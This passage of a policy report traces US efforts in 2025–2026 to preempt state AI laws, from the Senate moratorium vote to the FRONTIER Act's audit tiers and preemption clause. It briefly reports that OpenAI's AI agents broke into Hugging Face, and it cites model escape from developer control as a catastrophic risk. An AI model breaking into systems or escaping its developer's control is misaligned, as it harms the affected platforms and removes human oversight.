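On Sunday, 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a revision that cut the ban from ten years to five. It named several kinds of generally applicable law that states could still enforce, including laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Blackburn said she was pleased that the text would now exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", as PYMNTS reported.

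The revision also fixed much of the faulty list of exceptions. To be exempt, a state law now had to meet the limits on fees and pass either the test for laws that help AI spread or the test for generally applicable laws. A statute against racial discrimination in hiring would no longer have failed merely because its purpose was not to promote AI.

But the exemption now had a qualification. It covered general laws that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" while reasonably serving their broader purpose. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argued that this qualification applied to every kind of law on the list. On that reading, the ELVIS Act would probably have lost its protection, because most of its burden falls on AI companies. A coalition of more than 130 organizations made the same point about child safety laws written in response to algorithms. The AFL-CIO,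 the main US labor federation, feared that companies could use the wording even against ordinary claims for negligence or fraud. Its statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* disagreed, arguing that generally applicable laws had always been safe and that the revision only named some examples. In its view, states were more likely to exploit the exemption by regulating AI under another name.

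The institute was too confident about the earlier drafts, because their wording left even general laws in doubt. Its reading of the compromise is more reasonable for a statute like the hiring law, which treats an AI tool and a paper test alike. For laws written with AI in mind, the critics had the better case. A court might have hesitated to deny protection to Tennessee's voice law, since the text named voice protection as an example, but the state could have spent years in court before the question was settled.

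### The night of 30 June

On Monday, 30 June, the Senate began a "vote-a-rama", a long series of votes on amendments to the budget bill. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the AI provision. Opposition to the compromise grew through the day, and that evening Blackburn abandoned it, less than 24 hours after agreeing to it.

In a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the wording could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not reject preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to pass preemptive federal laws on children's safety and online privacy before it stopped states from acting.

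Blackburn then joined Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in supporting a new amendment to strike the provision. When the Senate reached the issue early on Tuesday morning, Cruz called up the compromise and complained that "the other side" had backed out. He said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", and he blamed its failure on outside interests, including China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the moratorium.

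Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. He said many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn argued that states had protected children and entertainers while Congress had failed to legislate on new technology, and she asked for a recorded vote. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote to keep the provision.

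The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

### How to read the vote

The 99–1 vote greatly overstates opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to strike the provision, as did Republicans who had been ready to accept the compromise. Once he withdrew the compromise, they had little reason to go on record supporting an unpopular ten-year ban that was about to lose anyway.

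The vote had looked much closer the day before. Even with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus in favor, striking the provision required four Republican votes. Andrews counts four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who had vocally opposed the provision from the start. If the compromise had won her over and nobody else had changed sides, the vote would have been 50–50 and the amendment would have failed. Cruz's claim that the deal would have "passed easily" is hard to test, but an opponent, Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also thought the moratorium might have survived only hours earlier.

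The vote was still a defeat for the moratorium. Its supporters had the backing of the White House and some of the largest technology companies, yet they lost the one Republican opponent they had won over. But many of the senators who voted to strike it would have accepted some form of federal preemption. Cantwell, who had led the Democratic opposition, said afterwards that the result would allow senators to work together on a national AI framework. Guthrie intended to try again, saying, "We're still gonna work it".

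## Proposals to override state AI laws since July 2025

Supporters of preemption soon turned to another bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year. It nearly always becomes law, so members often try to attach proposals that might fail alone. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were considering adding a ban on state AI laws to it. Trump publicly backed the idea.

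The leaders never published a text, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell which state laws the ban would displace or whether companies would take on any federal duties in return. The defense bill also needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. State officials who had fought the moratorium objected again. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for the proposal, and the final version left it out.

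### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast, it also made any state with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" money from BEAD, which is what a state has left after paying for its broadband networks. The order imposed no safety duties on AI companies.

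A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law already conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Obernolte's argument about interstate commerce is weaker in court than in Congress. Congress can override state rules that burden national trade, but judges are reluctant to strike them down when Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

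The funding limit has a similar problem, because Congress had refused Cruz's proposal to tie broadband money to state AI laws. A state that lost money under the order could argue that the president had no authority to add that condition without Congress.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but states kept legislating despite the order. The order had criticized Colorado's AI Act by name, and Colorado replaced that law in May. The order may have added to the pressure to replace it, though Colorado had already postponed the Act in August 2025. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although CCIA had asked him to veto it and warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a safety bill for the most capable models.

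### The White House framework of March 2026

The order also required White House advisers to recommend legislation. In a framework published on 20 March 2026, they called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The White House also proposed some protections for children but opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

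Guthrie and other House leaders pledged to legislate on the framework. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed it but warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge".

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cyber capabilities. Until then, he writes, the administration had dismissed national security risks from AI and had mostly tried to preempt state safety laws. By June the White House had issued an executive order on AI security.

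### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Trahan, who had taken opposite sides on the moratorium, released a joint draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It would bar state laws on AI development for three years but leave laws on AI use alone. A state could still regulate how an employer uses a hiring tool, but according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), California could not enforce AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

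The draft offered much more in return than the 2025 moratorium had. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists rules on transparency, critical safety incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) proposed $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, which then received $15 million.

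The sponsors said they would "federalize" three state laws on frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But the ban covered AI development generally, so it applied to state laws well beyond those three.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer groups opposed it. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. The claim that Big Tech was celebrating was overstated, since the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opponents in industry too.

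Bullock's criticism is harder for the sponsors to dismiss because he called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He nevertheless thought its sweeping preemption of state laws made it worse than no bill. He believed the sponsors could fix the draft, whereas Public Citizen objected to any loss of state power.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department. On 23 July they introduced the result as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, including two other members of Energy and Commerce, Republican Erin Houchin and Democrat Scott Peters, but not Guthrie.

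The bill covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Larger developers have more duties, and each tier in this table includes the duties of the tiers above it. The money thresholds apply to the previous three years.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
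| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a federally licensed verifier, which must report at least every six months |

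Each year, an auditor would check whether a company has followed its own safety framework. For the largest companies only, a verifier would also judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines narrowly enough to exclude a biased hiring tool. The definition covers only cases where a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

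The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Breaking the reporting and audit rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day for each violation. States would lose some power to write rules, but their attorneys general could help enforce the federal ones by suing to collect those penalties, and could choose to receive the companies' reports.

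One weakness is that officials could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

### What Section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

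- disclosure of how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks;
- audits and verification of that work by outsiders; and
- reporting of safety and security incidents to government.

Outside those areas, states would keep their powers. The bill also protects generally applicable laws, rules on the use of AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for a state government's own AI. A law needs to fit only one of these exceptions, which avoids the "and" problem in the 2025 House clause. California's training-data law would also probably remain in force, except where its disclosures concern catastrophic risk.

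Section 9(b) imposes ceiling preemption in the three areas. The sponsors had narrowed the June draft's ban, which would have lasted three years, and removed its end date.

The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, which would leave California's SB 53 in force. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A court would have to decide how much weight to give that summary.

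For Section 9, "developer" includes anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, however small. The bill's limits on state disclosure and audit laws still apply mainly to the largest models, because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of those models. Its limit on state incident reporting laws has no such restriction, so a state might lose the power to require incident reports from a smaller developer that has no federal duty to make them.

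Section 9 has no delayed start, but developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. The verifier requirement would start even later, because the Commerce Department must first license a verifier. State rules could therefore lapse before the federal replacements began. One of the bill's supporters, quoted in a statement on Capitol Releases, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal ones were ready.

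Other reactions were more favorable than in June. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, supported the bill. The advocacy group ARI was more cautious in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

### Trahan's revision and a state audit rule

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would turn Section 9(b) into floor preemption, meaning that state laws more protective than the federal rules would stay in force. She has not released the bill's full text.

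The three versions differ in how they would treat a stricter state audit rule. Suppose a company has trained a model above the threshold, earned $200 million and spent $2 billion on AI development over three years. Its home state requires an outside expert to judge every six months whether the company's safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate.

Under the June draft, the state could not enforce this rule for three years, because the rule regulates development. The state could resume enforcement afterwards unless Congress extended the ban.

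The July bill would permanently override the state's rule, which concerns outside verification. None of the bill's exceptions would protect the rule, because it targets developers. The company would instead have a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework. That framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements, but the company is too small to need a verifier. The state attorney general could sue if the company skipped the federal audit, but could not require the stricter state audit.

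Under the November revision, the state could keep its rule, and the company would have to satisfy both. One outside firm might be able to do both jobs, which would reduce the cost.

It is harder to judge whether a state audit is "more protective" if it is more frequent than the federal one but covers only cybersecurity. The answer depends on how the final text defines that phrase. The SAFE AI Act, a separate proposal, is also still only an outline, so it cannot be tested in this way either.

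### The $600 billion estimate

A floor would give industry much less than it has asked for. Companies would gain a common minimum but would still have to check every state for stricter rules. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill.

CCIA's case for a single rulebook rests partly on an estimate published in November 2025 by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener. He calculated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue. He reasoned that fewer state rules would lead businesses to adopt AI faster, which would raise productivity and therefore tax revenue.

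Each step is plausible, but the total depends on the size of each effect. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA supplied its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws barely slow adoption, most of the $561 billion disappears. Some rules could even increase adoption by making customers trust AI products more.

The estimate also has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act. A hospital or bank deciding whether to adopt AI is more likely to worry about rules on using it, which the bill would leave to the states. The bill would override state rules on catastrophic risk that mostly affect a handful of large developers. Those developers would save some money on duplicate audits and reports, but that benefit is different from the one Wagener estimated and probably much smaller.

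Safety groups care more about what happens if the federal rules prove too weak. Under a ceiling, a state that found a gap in the audit rules could only ask Congress to close it. That is a serious drawback when the technology changes faster than Congress acts. Industry's best reply is that the largest models are the same product in every state, so a single rule makes most sense for them. This argument is much stronger for rules on the largest models than it was for the 2025 moratorium, which also covered local uses of AI and offered no federal rule. But it justifies a ceiling only if the federal standard is good and someone keeps it up to date.

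Labor and consumer groups have a different concern, since their members mostly encounter AI at work or as customers. The July bill addresses much of this concern by leaving laws on AI use in place, as the June draft largely did. But the exception for those laws does not cover a rule that protects consumers by requiring developers to change how they build a model. Section 9(b) would, however, block such a rule only if it fell within one of the three areas.

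### What Energy and Commerce did

The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which started the dispute, spent most of its time on narrower AI questions. Its oversight subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots in November 2025 and another on AI and biosecurity on 17 December. The subcommittee's chair, John Joyce, said at the second hearing that the government had to keep assessing whether current safeguards were adequate, according to the committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025).

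The committee came closest to regulating AI products in its work on child online safety. In December 2025 its commerce subcommittee approved a package of bills that included the SAFE Bots Act, which would require chatbots to tell minors they are talking to AI. Democrats objected that parts of the package would override stronger state laws. According to the committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap*, the full committee also sent eight bills to the House at a markup that Guthrie presented as a step toward protecting children online.

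In July 2026 the committee marked up 29 bills, several of them about the electricity that AI data centers use. Legis1 reported that the committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to keep the cost of that electricity off household bills. On 18 November Guthrie asked the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department for briefings on Nvidia's compliance with export law.

None of this settled which state AI laws should survive. Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925 three days after the July markup began, and the committee appears not to have marked up the bill by the end of November. The House Science Committee advanced the ten AI bills in June.

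Members pressed for action after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, then sought a September markup and new language on containing AI models. On 16 September Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members urged House leaders to act on such "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". Their letter, which Trahan's office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), said dozens of bipartisan bills had already cleared committees.

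### The position in December 2026

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, is expected to replace Guthrie as chair and would then decide whether the bill gets a markup.

Pallone opposed the 2025 moratorium but called for strong federal AI legislation, and his 2022 privacy bill would have overridden some state laws. His record suggests that he would consider preemption if the federal rules were strong enough. A federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, would limit state authority less than his privacy bill would have. Republicans will still have influence over legislation through the Senate's 60-vote threshold and Trump's veto.
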